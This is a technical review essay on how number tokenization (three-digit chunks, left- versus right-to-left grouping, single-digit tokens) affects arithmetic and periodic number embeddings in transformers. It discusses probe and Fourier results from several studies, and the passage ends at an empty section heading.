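In the sum 347862 + 231459 = 579321, a three-digit tokenizer splits the first number into 347 and 862, the second into 231 and 459, and the answer into 579 and 321. The lower chunks add up to 862 + 459 = 1321, which no single token represents, so the model has to output 321 and carry 1 to the upper chunks, where 347 + 231 + 1 = 579.

Number the chunks from the right, starting at 0. If the chunks of both numbers and the answer line up, which not every tokenizer ensures, each output token satisfies

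c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000

Splitting numbers into three-digit chunks amounts to writing them in base 1,000. The carry γ_i is 0 for the lowest chunk. For every other chunk, it is 1 if the sum in the chunk below reached 1,000 and 0 otherwise. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) describes column addition in any base as addition modulo the base plus a rule for carrying. A learner then needs only a finite addition table and the carry rule to add numbers of any length.

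With one token per number, the sum consists of the five tokens 347862, +, 231459, = and 579321. The answer token is a + b, with no carry or wrap-around.

The wrap-around determines which remainders a model can add without further information. The table compares the remainder obtained by adding those of 862 and 459 with the actual remainder of the answer token, 321.

| Divisor | 862 | 459 | Predicted | 321 |
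|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

The prediction works for 2, 4, 5 and 10 because they divide 1,000, so subtracting 1,000 from a sum such as 1,321 doesn't change its remainder. For 3, 7 and 9, the prediction also depends on whether the sum reached 1,000. When each number is a single token, remainders add correctly for every divisor, so addition gives no period an advantage over the others. Fu and colleagues point out that single-token sums below 1,000 are the same modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111.

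A model could add whole numbers without circles by placing them on a line, adding the two positions and choosing the answer nearest to the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares adding along a line to using a slide rule, and contrasts it with the rotations that networks learn for modular addition. The sum of 862 and 459 is 1,321, which is past the end of a slide rule that stops at 999 but wraps around to 321 on a circle with 1,000 marks.

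Fu and colleagues write that multi-token addition forces a model to solve modular subproblems. The model does have to output each chunk of the sum modulo 1,000, but it doesn't have to represent numbers on circles to do so. It could add the chunks on a line and subtract 1,000 if the result has reached 1,000, which it has to check for the carry anyway. The argument therefore makes periodic embeddings likely but not certain, and the evidence for them has to come from trained models.

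### Models trained only on addition

Fu and colleagues also trained their transformer from random weights on addition only. Each run used 3 billion tokens, and they computed the loss only on the answers. For the main comparison, they ran two random seeds with each optimizer, Muon and AdamW.

In the nine-digit task, each of the two numbers had one to nine digits, with all lengths well represented. The three-digit task contained every pair of numbers with a sum of at most 999, so that every number was a single token. Another experiment used six-digit addition with two different tokenizers.

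| Sums | Tokenizer | Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 | Probes for those remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of 1–9 digits | up to three digits per token | sharp, with both optimizers | near perfect |
| Answers up to 999 | one token per number | vary with optimizer and seed | near chance |
| Up to six digits | up to three digits per token | present | successful |
| Up to six digits | one token for most numbers | absent | unsuccessful |

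The nine-digit models learned smoothly and reached near-perfect accuracy on new sums. Fu and colleagues also fitted a stricter probe that projects each embedding onto a circle and chooses the nearest of ten equally spaced points. It identified the last digit of 84% of held-out numbers for a nine-digit model and 11% for a three-digit model, compared with 10% for guessing. Last digits in the nine-digit model are therefore separable and arranged roughly in a circle, like the numbers on a clock.

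In the three-digit runs, Muon produced peaks at frequencies unrelated to the usual periods. With AdamW, one seed first memorized its training sums and began to solve new ones after roughly 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. The other seed never fitted all its training sums and never solved new ones. These results agree with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 XL lacked the usual peaks when trained from scratch, also with only single-token numbers.

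Fu and colleagues report probe scores near chance for the three-digit task as a whole, which would include the AdamW run that learned to solve new sums. If it does, a network can learn addition even when a linear probe cannot read the numbers' last digits from its embeddings.

The nine-digit and three-digit tasks differ in how often problems repeat, as well as in the wrap-around. There are only 500,500 possible three-digit sums, and the models went through them about 1,000 times, while the longer sums in the nine-digit task would hardly ever repeat. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on another arithmetic task and found a long delay between fitting the training set and solving new problems only when the training set contained few different numbers. Training repeatedly on a small set of problems could also explain some of the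 instability in the three-digit runs.

The six-digit comparison is better in this respect because the sums cover the same range with both tokenizers. But a six-digit tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each token gets much less training. At the usual width of 1,024, the embedding table alone would have about a billion parameters. Fu and colleagues report spectra and probe results but not accuracy on the sums, so the missing structure could also mean that this model never learned to add.

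To test the effect of wrap-around alone, one could keep one token per number and train a model to compute sums modulo 1,000. Nanda and colleagues trained a network this way with modulus 113, and its embeddings became periodic, so periodic embeddings don't require several tokens per number. In ordinary addition, splitting numbers into several tokens matters because it introduces a modulus that the task doesn't otherwise have.

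### Why 2, 5 and 10

The formula for c_i explains why periods that divide 1,000 are useful, but not why a network would learn them rather than other periods. Fu and colleagues argue that training on remainders modulo 1,000 should increase Φ_1000, the power at the harmonics of period 1,000, because their models score each answer with its own embedding. They infer that Φ_T should also be substantial for every T that divides 1,000.

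That inference has a gap because, with 1,000 embeddings, each number is alone in its residue class modulo 1,000. Φ_1000 is therefore just the total power outside k = 0. That total is positive in any table whose vectors are not all identical, and it does not show how the power is spread over the frequencies.

A network could add modulo 1,000 without any wave of period 2, 5 or 10. For example, a wave that makes seven full turns between 0 and 1,000 advances by 2.52° per number. Rotations by these angles add correctly modulo 1,000 because the wave returns to its starting angle at 1,000. The wave has a period of about 142.9 and gives all 1,000 numbers different angles, so it doesn't group them by last digit. The network trained modulo 113 used waves of this sort, which were the only ones available because 113 is prime.

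Networks trained on addition with a composite modulus could combine exact remainders for the factors of the modulus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) began with the hypothesis that they would, but found that they often learned only one frequency that corresponded to exact residue classes, alongside others that grouped numbers only approximately. The fact that 1,000 has factors is therefore not enough to explain the clean peaks in the nine-digit models.

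One possible explanation is resistance to noise. A wave of period 10 puts the numbers at ten points, 36° apart, while the wave with seven turns leaves only 0.36° between neighbouring points. A network can probably learn a rough version of the period-10 wave sooner, and even a rough version narrows 1,000 possible answers to 100. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Chunked addition also can't explain all the periodic structure in models trained on ordinary text. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are easier to read than those after division by 3, 7 and 9, which Fu and colleagues suggest is due to the tokenizer. But the same contrast appears in the transformer that could use only one number at a time and so couldn't learn sums. In that transformer, the contrast must come from how people use decimal numbers in text. Chunked addition could strengthen the pattern in models that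 see many long sums.

### Addition in other bases

To test whether the periods come from the decimal system, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes perfectly predicted remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in the base-10 model, and by 3, 5 and 15 in the base-15 model. In the base-16 model, the peaks appeared at seemingly arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than guessing.

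The change from 2 and 10 to 3 and 15 is strong evidence that the base affects which remainders a model learns from addition. Transformers have no built-in preference for 2, 5 and 10 that would persist if the base changed.

Fu and colleagues explain the three results with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if two numbers have no common factor, the remainders after division by each determine the remainder after division by their product. The remainders after division by 2 and 5 therefore determine the last decimal digit, so a model can add modulo 2 and modulo 5 separately. For example, 7 + 8 is odd and divisible by 5, so it ends in 5. Fifteen splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 can't be split into two smaller numbers without a common factor. Fu and colleagues conclude that the base-16 model has too little incentive to learn parity.

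The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. Since 2 divides 16, the parity of a sum modulo 16 depends only on the parities of the two numbers. For example, 7 plus 12 is 19, which in base 16 has a last digit of 3 and a carry. Odd plus even gives odd, just as in base 10. Parity is therefore a quotient of arithmetic modulo 16, and so are remainders after division by 4 and 8.

In base 16, the last digit cannot be rebuilt from smaller remainders that are independent of each other. A number's remainder after division by 8 already determines its parity, so parity adds no information. Parity is still useful as a first step in any even base. If all answers are equally common, learning whether the answer is even or odd halves the number of candidates and lowers the loss at that token by ln 2, about 0.69.

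The theorem also fits the decimal case less well than it seems. With three-digit chunks, the modulus is 1,000, not 10, and the only way to split 1,000 into two factors greater than 1 with no common factor is 8 × 125. Applying the theorem would therefore give remainders after division by 8 and 125. A model could learn remainders after division by 2 and 5 because 2 divides 8 and 5 divides 125, but by the same reasoning it could learn parity in base 16.

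### Powers of two in other tasks

Experiments on other tasks confirm that transformers can learn parity when the modulus or base is a power of two. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences in which each number x is followed by (a · x + c) mod 2048. Every number from 0 to 2047 had its own token, and the model used the same embedding table for input and output, as Fu and colleagues' models do. The direction of greatest variation in the embeddings separated even numbers from odd ones, and the next two directions separated the four remainders after division by 4.

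Since 2048 is 2^11, it can't be split into the coprime factors greater than 1 that the Chinese Remainder Theorem requires. However, parity is more clearly useful for this task than for addition. With modulus 16, a = 5 and c = 3, a sequence starting at 1 continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat every four steps. A model can predict these features from earlier numbers before it can predict the numbers themselves.

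Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers, and wrote the inputs in different bases with one token per digit. In base 1,024, a power of two, each token has 1,024 possible values, close to the 1,000 of a three-digit chunk. The model learned to recognize the common divisors 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 in this base, which required it to sort 1,024 arbitrary symbols by their divisibility by powers of two.

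In base 1,000, which corresponds to three-digit chunks, Charton's model first learned divisors that are products of 2s and 5s. It began to recognize 3 only after about 188 rounds of 300,000 examples, and then learned it within five more rounds. The last token is enough to test divisibility by 2 or 5, while divisibility by 3 depends on all the tokens. The order of difficulty is the same in the language models, with 2 and 5 easier than 3, although Charton's task is itself about divisibility.

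Gomezjurado Gonzalez's experiments suggest that carries can matter more than the factors of the base. Her transformers used one token per digit and had to output n/2 for an even number n and 3n + 1 for an odd one. They needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6, and about 5,500 in base 16. With enough training numbers, they reached full accuracy in every base.

When 3n + 1 is computed in a base divisible by 3, the carry out of each digit depends only on that digit, while in other bases a carry can travel through several digits. Gomezjurado Gonzalez used this difference to predict, before training, which bases would be easy. When she replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, bases 6 and 12 became as hard as 8 and 16, although both 6 and 12 split into coprime factors. A base's factors alone therefore don't determine how easily a transformer learns arithmetic in it. She measured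 how much data the models need, not whether their embeddings are periodic.

The task can even teach models remainders that are hard to read from a number's digits. In an odd base, a number's parity depends on all its digits. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), which studied a longer version of the same halving-and-tripling calculation, reports that models reading numbers in odd bases still learned to classify them by their remainders after division by powers of two. Fu and colleagues' conclusion that models inherit their periods from the numeral system therefore holds for addition, where the base creates the wrap-around, but not for arithmetic in general.

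Two explanations remain for the base-16 result. The model may not have learned to add. Fu and colleagues again report only the spectrum and probe results, not whether the model's sums were correct. Or it may have learned to add using waves like the one with seven turns, which would produce peaks at unexpected frequencies and leave parity unreadable. If its tokens held three digits, the modulus was 16³ = 4,096, which allows many such waves. Accuracy on new sums and results from several seeds would help decide between the two.

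### Input tokens and output tokens

A tokenizer normally splits a model's input and output numbers the same way, so Fu and colleagues' comparisons don't show which of the two matters. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann tested the two separately. They trained transformers with about 3.4 million parameters on sums up to 999, and tokenized the inputs and the answers either as whole numbers or as single digits, in all four combinations. Digits came units first, so a model could work out each digit of the answer before it needed the next.

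They start from the fact that training computes the loss one output token at a time. To write 578 as one token, a model has to choose among 1,000 answers, and the loss doesn't distinguish a wrong answer with two correct digits from one with none. Writing the digits in reverse order, as 8, 7 and 5, divides the problem into three choices among ten, each with its own feedback.

The researchers selected the five most accurate checkpoints for each combination. They then probed the hidden state at the equals sign for the digits of the answer, before the model had written anything.

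| Input | Output | Sums fully correct | Digits a linear probe finds | Digits a circular probe finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100.0% | units | units |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | all three | all three |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | units | units |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | all three, units less clearly | none |

Linear probes show that how much of the answer a model has computed at the equals sign depends on how it tokenizes the output. Models that output one digit at a time have computed only the units digit, however the input is tokenized, while models that output whole numbers have computed all three digits.

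In Gomezjurado Gonzalez's models, such a probe could read a number's remainder after division by 8 from an untrained network as well as from a trained one, because the input already contained the last digit. This is less of a concern here, because the probes look for digits of an answer that the model has not yet written. The probes also failed to find the tens and hundreds in two of the combinations, which shows that they can't do the addition themselves.

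The case for an output effect on accuracy is weaker. Baeumel and colleagues base it mainly on training curves, in which models with the same kind of output behaved alike. But among the selected checkpoints, switching the output from digits to whole numbers lowers average accuracy by 7.2 points, and switching the input lowers it by 7.5. The large drop occurs only when the input and output both use whole numbers. These checkpoints are the best of many runs with different settings, so they don't give a precise estimate of either effect, but they are no reason to ignore the input.

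The output account fits well with the wrap-around argument. An answer starts again at 0 after 9 if output tokens hold one digit, after 999 if they hold three, and never if they hold the whole number. When the input uses whole-number tokens and the output uses single-digit tokens, the first token the model writes is (a + b) mod 10. Grouping the 1,000 input tokens by their last digits therefore directly helps the model predict this token, even though each input number is a single token. The circular probe finds the units digit in these models, as this reasoning predicts.

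The circular probe also provides the main evidence that output format alone does not explain the circles. In two combinations of input and output format, the model writes the answer as a whole number, without any wrap-around. Of these two, the probe finds circles only in the one with digit input. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models with whole numbers on both sides represent the digits in some other form. Digit input may lead a network to add column by column inside its layers, which would involve remainders modulo 10 regardless of the output format.

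These probes look for the digits of the answer in hidden states, not for periodicity in the embeddings. A network can compute a sum's units digit in its hidden states even if its embedding table has no peak at period 10. A more direct test would be a Fourier transform of the embeddings in the two combinations with whole-number input. If the output side is responsible, peaks and readable last digits should appear when the model outputs digits and be missing or irregular when it outputs whole numbers.

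In normal digit order, the first digit the model writes is the hundreds digit, which can depend on a carry from the tens. Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order with models that write digits. Probe accuracy for the second digit of the answer rose from 11% to 29% with digit input and from 12% to 69% with whole-number input. The models had partly computed the second digit before writing it, because working out the carry required it.

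A model with three-digit chunks faces the same problem when it writes 579 before 321, because it has to know whether 862 + 459 reaches 1,000. The hundreds digits are enough here, since 8 + 4 is more than 10, so finding the carry mostly requires knowing the approximate size of the numbers. The last digits, 2 and 9, matter when the model writes 321.

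## Left-to-right and right-to-left chunking

The rule that each answer token is a sum modulo 1,000 holds only if the tokens of both addends and the answer cover the same places. Whether they do depends on which end of the number the tokenizer starts from. For 999 + 5678 = 6677, the two directions give these tokens:

| Direction | First addend | Second addend | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to left | 999 | 5 / 678 | 6 / 677 |
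| Left to right | 999 | 567 / 8 | 667 / 7 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, the last token of every number holds its ones, tens and hundreds. In 5678 + 999 = 6677, the tokens of 5678 are 5 and 678. Since 678 + 999 = 1677, the answer's last token is 677, and the carry turns the 5 into a 6. Grouping from the left splits 5678 into 567 and 8, and 6677 into 667 and 7, but 999 is still a single token. The model has to split 999 into 99 and 9 to line up the place values. Then 8 + 9 = 17 gives the final 7 and a carry, and 567 + 99 + 1 = 667 gives the answer's first token.

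### What survives and what is lost

A model that ignored the misalignment and added the left-to-right tokens in order from the end would compute 999 + 8 = 1007, write 7, and carry 1 to 567. The result, 5687, is 990 too small but ends in the correct digit.

A number's last token always ends in its ones digit, whichever direction the tokenizer uses, so the remainders of the addends' last tokens after division by 2, 5 and 10 still determine those of the answer's last token. However, left-to-right chunking loses the single modular rule for every token. Unless both addends and the answer each fit into a single token, the tokens line up only if the lengths of all three numbers leave the same remainder after division by 3. In that case, the last tokens add modulo 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on how many digits they hold.

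The place value of a left-to-right token also depends on how many digits follow it. The token 567 represents 567 ones in 567, 567 tens in 5678 and 567 hundreds in 56789. The hidden state at 567 depends only on that token and earlier ones, so it can't represent the token's place value, and the model has to compute it at a later position.

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, attached a calculator module to an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The module had to copy each digit of a number into a numbered slot. Numbering the slots from the ones digit caused significant problems, which disappeared when they numbered them from the leftmost digit.

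Right-to-left chunking reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. The token 5 stands for thousands in 5 / 678 and millions in 5 / 678 / 901. In *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, Chetverina (2026) proposes marking each group with its size, as in 5m 678k 901, but has not yet tested the idea. Even without such marks, two right-to-left tokens cover the same place values whenever they are the same number of tokens from the end of their numbers.

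### Commas and GPT-3.5

The best-known evidence that chunking direction affects accuracy comes from *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5 on 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits. OpenAI's interface accepts text rather than tokens, so Singh and Strouse changed the grouping by adding commas, writing 8302080 as 8,302,080. The tokenizer has no tokens that combine digits and commas, so the commas force it to group digits from the right. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, or from 68 to 88 correct answers.

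Singh and Strouse tested several other reasons the commas might have helped. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and number signs in the same places worked about as well, which suggests that the gain didn't come from commas being a familiar way to write large numbers. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers, but extra spaces around the plus and equals signs did not produce the same gain, and neither did separators that kept the left-to-right groups.

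The model could also regroup the numbers itself. When the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with right-to-left groups before answering, it did almost as well as when it received the problem in that form. Changing only the format of the answer helped much less.

The researchers generated 1,300 addition problems with controlled lengths. Grouping digits from right to left produced only 25 errors. With left-to-right grouping, accuracy was about 94% when the answer was as long as the longer addend, but 8.25% when the answer was longer than both addends.

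GPT-3.5 failed when the answer's tokens lined up with neither addend. Misalignment between the addends can't explain this collapse. In six of the nine length combinations in the 94% group, the addends had different lengths, so their left-to-right tokens didn't line up, but GPT-3.5 still solved most of these problems.

Among the longer answers, almost every wrong one had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the first tokens are 830 and 352, which add up to 1182. The answer's first token is 118, so the remaining 2, plus a carry, begins the second token. GPT-3.5 may have gotten this digit wrong because it belongs to the sum of the first tokens but appears in the answer's second token, though Singh and Strouse leave the mechanism open.

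Nearly all the other errors, in both directions, were off by one in the last digit of an answer token. A wrong carry from the next token would produce this error. The total number of carries in a problem had no clear effect on accuracy.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9% with commas. The gap was smaller in the June version but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models overcome the problem more easily, assuming that Turbo was smaller than GPT-4.

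### Changing the tokens directly

With open models, researchers can change the chunking direction without adding separators. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when they grouped the digits from the right, without retraining the model. This is strong evidence that the tokens matter, not only the commas.

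A similar test in Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* found a smaller gain. Right-to-left grouping raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's average accuracy on addition from 69.9% to 79.1%, but did not significantly change its accuracy on subtraction, multiplication or division. When the sum had one more digit than the addends, right-to-left groups were better at most addend lengths, but left-to-right groups were slightly better when that length was a multiple of three.

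At those lengths, the chunking direction changes only the answer's tokens. For example, 999 + 111 = 1110 has the same input tokens either way, but the answer is 111 / 0 from the left and 1 / 110 from the right. Llama 3 did slightly better with the misaligned, left-to-right answer, perhaps because it had learned to write numbers that way, so answer alignment doesn't explain the whole effect in this model.

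Hugging Face also trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Two of them used the same three-digit vocabulary but split numbers into chunks from opposite directions. The table gives their accuracy on arithmetic problems.

| Digits | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 75% |
| 2 | 43% | 46% |
| 3 | 7% | 11% |
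| 4 | 4% | 6% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% |

The right-to-left model does better at every length, and Hugging Face describes most of the improvements as significant, except in multiplication. But the gap is about as large for one-digit numbers, which both directions chunk identically, as for longer ones, so some of it may be random variation between training runs. The tests on Llama are better evidence about direction because they compare both directions on the same trained model.

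Effects of three-digit tokens also appear in newer models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add pairs of equally long numbers with up to 100 digits. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. At these lengths, left-to-right and right-to-left chunking divide the numbers into the same tokens.

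Answers with more digits than the addends can't explain this pattern, because they make up about 60% of sums of two random numbers of the same length, whatever that length is. GPT-5 may regroup the digits from the right before adding, as GPT-3.5 could when prompted. Addends whose length is a multiple of three would not need regrouping.

Bie and colleagues also found answers that matched the sum with one addend shifted sideways. In GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, the most common shift was three digits, the width of a full token. In the Gemini and Gemma models, it was one digit, which fits Gemma's single-digit tokens. These shifts suggest that models sometimes align the wrong tokens when adding.

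### Which tokenizers chunk from the right

Most tokenizers with three-digit chunks still start from the left, including a recent one adapted for Indian languages, which *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes.

Arcee's Trinity models are the clearest current exception. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* cites Singh and Strouse's result as the reason for grouping digits from the right. It also reports that the first version, which used a pattern that looked ahead to count the remaining digits, could take minutes to tokenize documents with very long digit strings. Arcee replaced it with a procedure that limits each run to 510 digits, separates the first one or two digits if the run's length isn't a multiple of three, and divides the rest into threes. This produces the same tokens for numbers of up to 510 digits, so the models didn't need retraining.

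Claude's direction remains uncertain. Hugging Face mentions a rumour that it groups from the right, and Desyatirikov's token counts can't settle the question.

### Direction and periodic structure

Researchers have measured how chunking direction affects accuracy, but its effect on periodic structure has only been inferred. No published study appears to compare Fourier spectra or remainder probes between models that differ only in chunking direction.

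Fu and colleagues don't say whether the tokenizer in their addition experiments split numbers from the left or the right. Their derivation matches tokens from the right, but they describe the three-digit tokenizer in a related experiment as similar to Llama 3's, which splits from the left. Their addends have one to nine digits, and they don't mention padding shorter numbers with zeros, which would align the tokens. If the tokenizer split from the left, and the two lengths were independent and evenly distributed, the tokens would line up in only about a third of the problems.

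The nine-digit models nevertheless had near-perfect probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Left-to-right chunks could explain these periods even better than addition modulo 1,000 does. If the numbers in 347 + 5678 = 6025 are split from the left, their last tokens are 347, 8 and 5. A wave that makes seven full turns between 0 and 1,000 works for addition modulo 1,000, but here the angles of 347 and 8 add up to the angle of 355, not that of 5. A wave of period 10 has the same angle at 355 and 5, so it gives the correct last digit. When numbers have mixed lengths, the last digit of a three-digit token would therefore be useful on its own.

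The base-16 result counts against this explanation. A model that adds base-16 numbers of different lengths from left-to-right chunks would also need each number's last digit, which determines its parity. But probes could not recover parity from Fu and colleagues' base-16 model, although that model may never have learned to add.

In models trained on ordinary text, direction probably has less influence on the peaks. Numbers up to 999 have the same tokens either way, and so do longer numbers written with commas. Direction does change how often some tokens appear, since 1994 becomes 199 / 4 from the left and 1 / 994 from the right. But neither direction is necessary for embeddings to encode the last digit, because a probe can recover it almost perfectly from the embeddings of GPT-2, which groups digits irregularly.

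Researchers could test part of this without training new models, because the models released with *TokEval* include one whose tokenizer aligns three-digit tokens from the right. Its embeddings can be analyzed with the same spectra and probes. For addition, a clean test would be to train two models on identical sums, changing only the chunking direction. Remainders after division by 8 would be especially informative because they depend on all three digits of a token. These remainders add correctly whenever full three-digit tokens line up. Right-to-left chunking ensures this for every token after the first, but left-to-right chunking does not.

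## Single-digit tokens and other ways to supply place value

A tokenizer that gives every digit its own token can't group digits from the wrong end, because no token covers more than one place. Models that use such tokenizers, such as Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3, have number embeddings only for the ten digits, so any periodic structure over larger numbers has to form in their hidden states.

### What ten embeddings can show

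In a table that stops at 9, no two numbers are ten apart, so nothing can repeat at that distance or fail to. The Fourier transform still returns a power for period 10, because with N = 10 the frequency k = 1 makes one turn over the whole table. That power describes how the ten digits are arranged, and it can be high without any circle. If the digits simply lay on a line at 0, 1, …, 9, the spectrum would be:

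| k | Period | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 3⅓ | 3.8 |
| 4 | 2½ | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

On an evenly spaced circle, all the power would be at k = 1 and its mirror image, k = 9. A circle and a line differ most in where they put 9, which is next to 0 on the circle and farthest from 0 on the line.

A model can also give each digit of a longer number its own circle in the hidden state. The circle for the ones digit makes a full turn every ten numbers, so it has period 10 in value. The circle for the tens digit makes a full turn every hundred numbers, and it moves in jumps. All the numbers from 340 to 349 are at 144°, and 350 is at 180°. In a spectrum over 0 to 999, about 97% of the tens circle's power is at period 100 and none is at period 10. A circle of ten digits therefore has period 10 in value only if it represents the ones digit.

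### Digits in the hidden states of two models

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) looked for such circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Levy and Geva gave each model the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, and took the hidden state at the last token. For each digit place, they fitted a circular probe, a linear map from the hidden state to a plane, trained to put the digit t at an angle of 36° × t. They used 1,800 numbers for fitting and 200 for testing, and counted a number as correct only if the probes got all its digits right. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, accuracy was 91% for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In Mistral's best layer, the probes made no errors on the test numbers.

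The two models tokenize these numbers differently. Mistral splits 347 into 3, 4 and 7, so it has to copy the first two digits to the position of the 7 before a probe can find them there. Llama 3 has a single token for 347 but splits 1347 into 134 and 7. The similar scores suggest that both models end up with separately readable digits at the last position, despite their different tokenizers. Without further training, the probes also identified up to 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama, although a word like "twenty-two" contains no digits to copy.

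Accuracy was much lower in every other base Levy and Geva tried, including 13 and 14, where these numbers have at most three digits instead of four. Accuracy in base 5 was higher than in most of the others, probably because 5 divides 10, 25 divides 100 and 125 divides 1,000, so the last few digits in base 5 depend only on the same number of final decimal digits.

A probe using a single circle with 2,000 points identified fewer than 1% of the numbers. Levy and Geva conclude that the models represent digits rather than whole values, but the comparison is uneven because the whole-value probe needs 200 times the precision. Neighbouring numbers are 0.18° apart on its circle, while neighbouring digits are 36° apart on a digit circle. Kadlčík and colleagues recovered exact values from embeddings by combining waves of many periods.

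Llama's mistakes are separate evidence that it represents numbers digit by digit. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100, and with four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If it represented numbers as noisy positions on a number line, its errors would mostly be small. When Llama had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time if they differed in the ones, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds, so numbers that were closer in value were not consistently harder to compare.

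### Whether the digits form a circle

A circular probe can succeed even if the model doesn't arrange the digits in a circle. If a model gave each of the ten digits its own independent direction, with every pair equally far apart, a linear map could still send those directions exactly to the corners of a decagon, in the usual order or any other. Hong and colleagues ran into a related problem when they first tried to shape number representations with a regression loss. They found that 90 number vectors with 4,096 entries each can be mapped linearly onto any target, even a shuffled one.

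Testing on held-out numbers doesn't remove this ambiguity, since new numbers contain the same ten digits. Probing for a circle with the digits in a shuffled order would be a useful control. Levy and Geva's study offers better evidence in a plot that doesn't use the probe. They averaged Llama's layer-5 hidden states by tens digit, and the ten averages formed a circular pattern in the plane of greatest variation.

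They also tried to change digits inside Llama. Half a turn on a circle of ten digits adds 5 modulo 10, so turning the tens digit of 375 should give 325. At layer 3, they reversed the part of the hidden state in the probe's plane, made it 19 times larger, and let the model complete "375 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended answer in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the ones, and a close answer in about half. A comparable change along a linear direction for value produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time.

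This shows that Llama uses the information in those planes, but ten independent directions, one for each digit, would respond similarly. If a state points only in the direction for 7, the enlarged reversal changes its component for 7 to −3.0, its component for 2 to 4.0, and its components for 1 and 3 to 3.2. The state now favours 2, with 1 and 3 close behind, because the probe imposed that order on the digits.

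Hong and colleagues obtained a clearer causal result with a fuller set of coordinates. In a partly trained OLMo 2 7B, they took the part of a number's hidden state that matched its ideal coordinates and replaced it with the corresponding part for a different number. Addition accuracy fell from 49% to 2%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The model therefore gets the numbers it adds from this part of the hidden state.

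### Remainders of longer numbers

A linear probe for remainders tests directly for periods in value, without assuming that the representation is circular. Fu and colleagues ran their last-token probes on numbers up to 999,999 in seven models, including Llama-3-8B, all with multi-digit tokens. The entries are kappa in percent.

| Model | mod 100 | mod 1,000 | mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
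| GPT-2 XL | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |

The Llama scores for T = 1,000 are weak evidence of whether the model combines tokens. If the numbers were drawn evenly, 90% had six digits, and Llama's last token holds the last three digits of each. Another 9% had five digits, with the hundreds digit in the earlier token. A probe that used only the last token could therefore score about 91%, close to the results of the two larger Llama models.

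GPT-2 is more informative. It splits numbers irregularly, so the last token can hold one, two or three digits, yet its scores are higher. The model therefore probably carries information about earlier digits to the last position. Fu and colleagues also report that the classes remain separable for T = 10,000, where telling them apart requires a fourth digit.

If each digit can be read separately from the hidden state, that would explain why these scores are so high while the scores for T = 7 stay at chance. The remainders after division by 100 and 1,000 are the last two and last three digits. But among numbers with the same remainder after division by 7, every digit is about equally common in every place. If a hidden state represented only the separate digits, the class means for T = 7 would nearly coincide, and a fitted linear probe would score close to chance.

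### Digits of an answer

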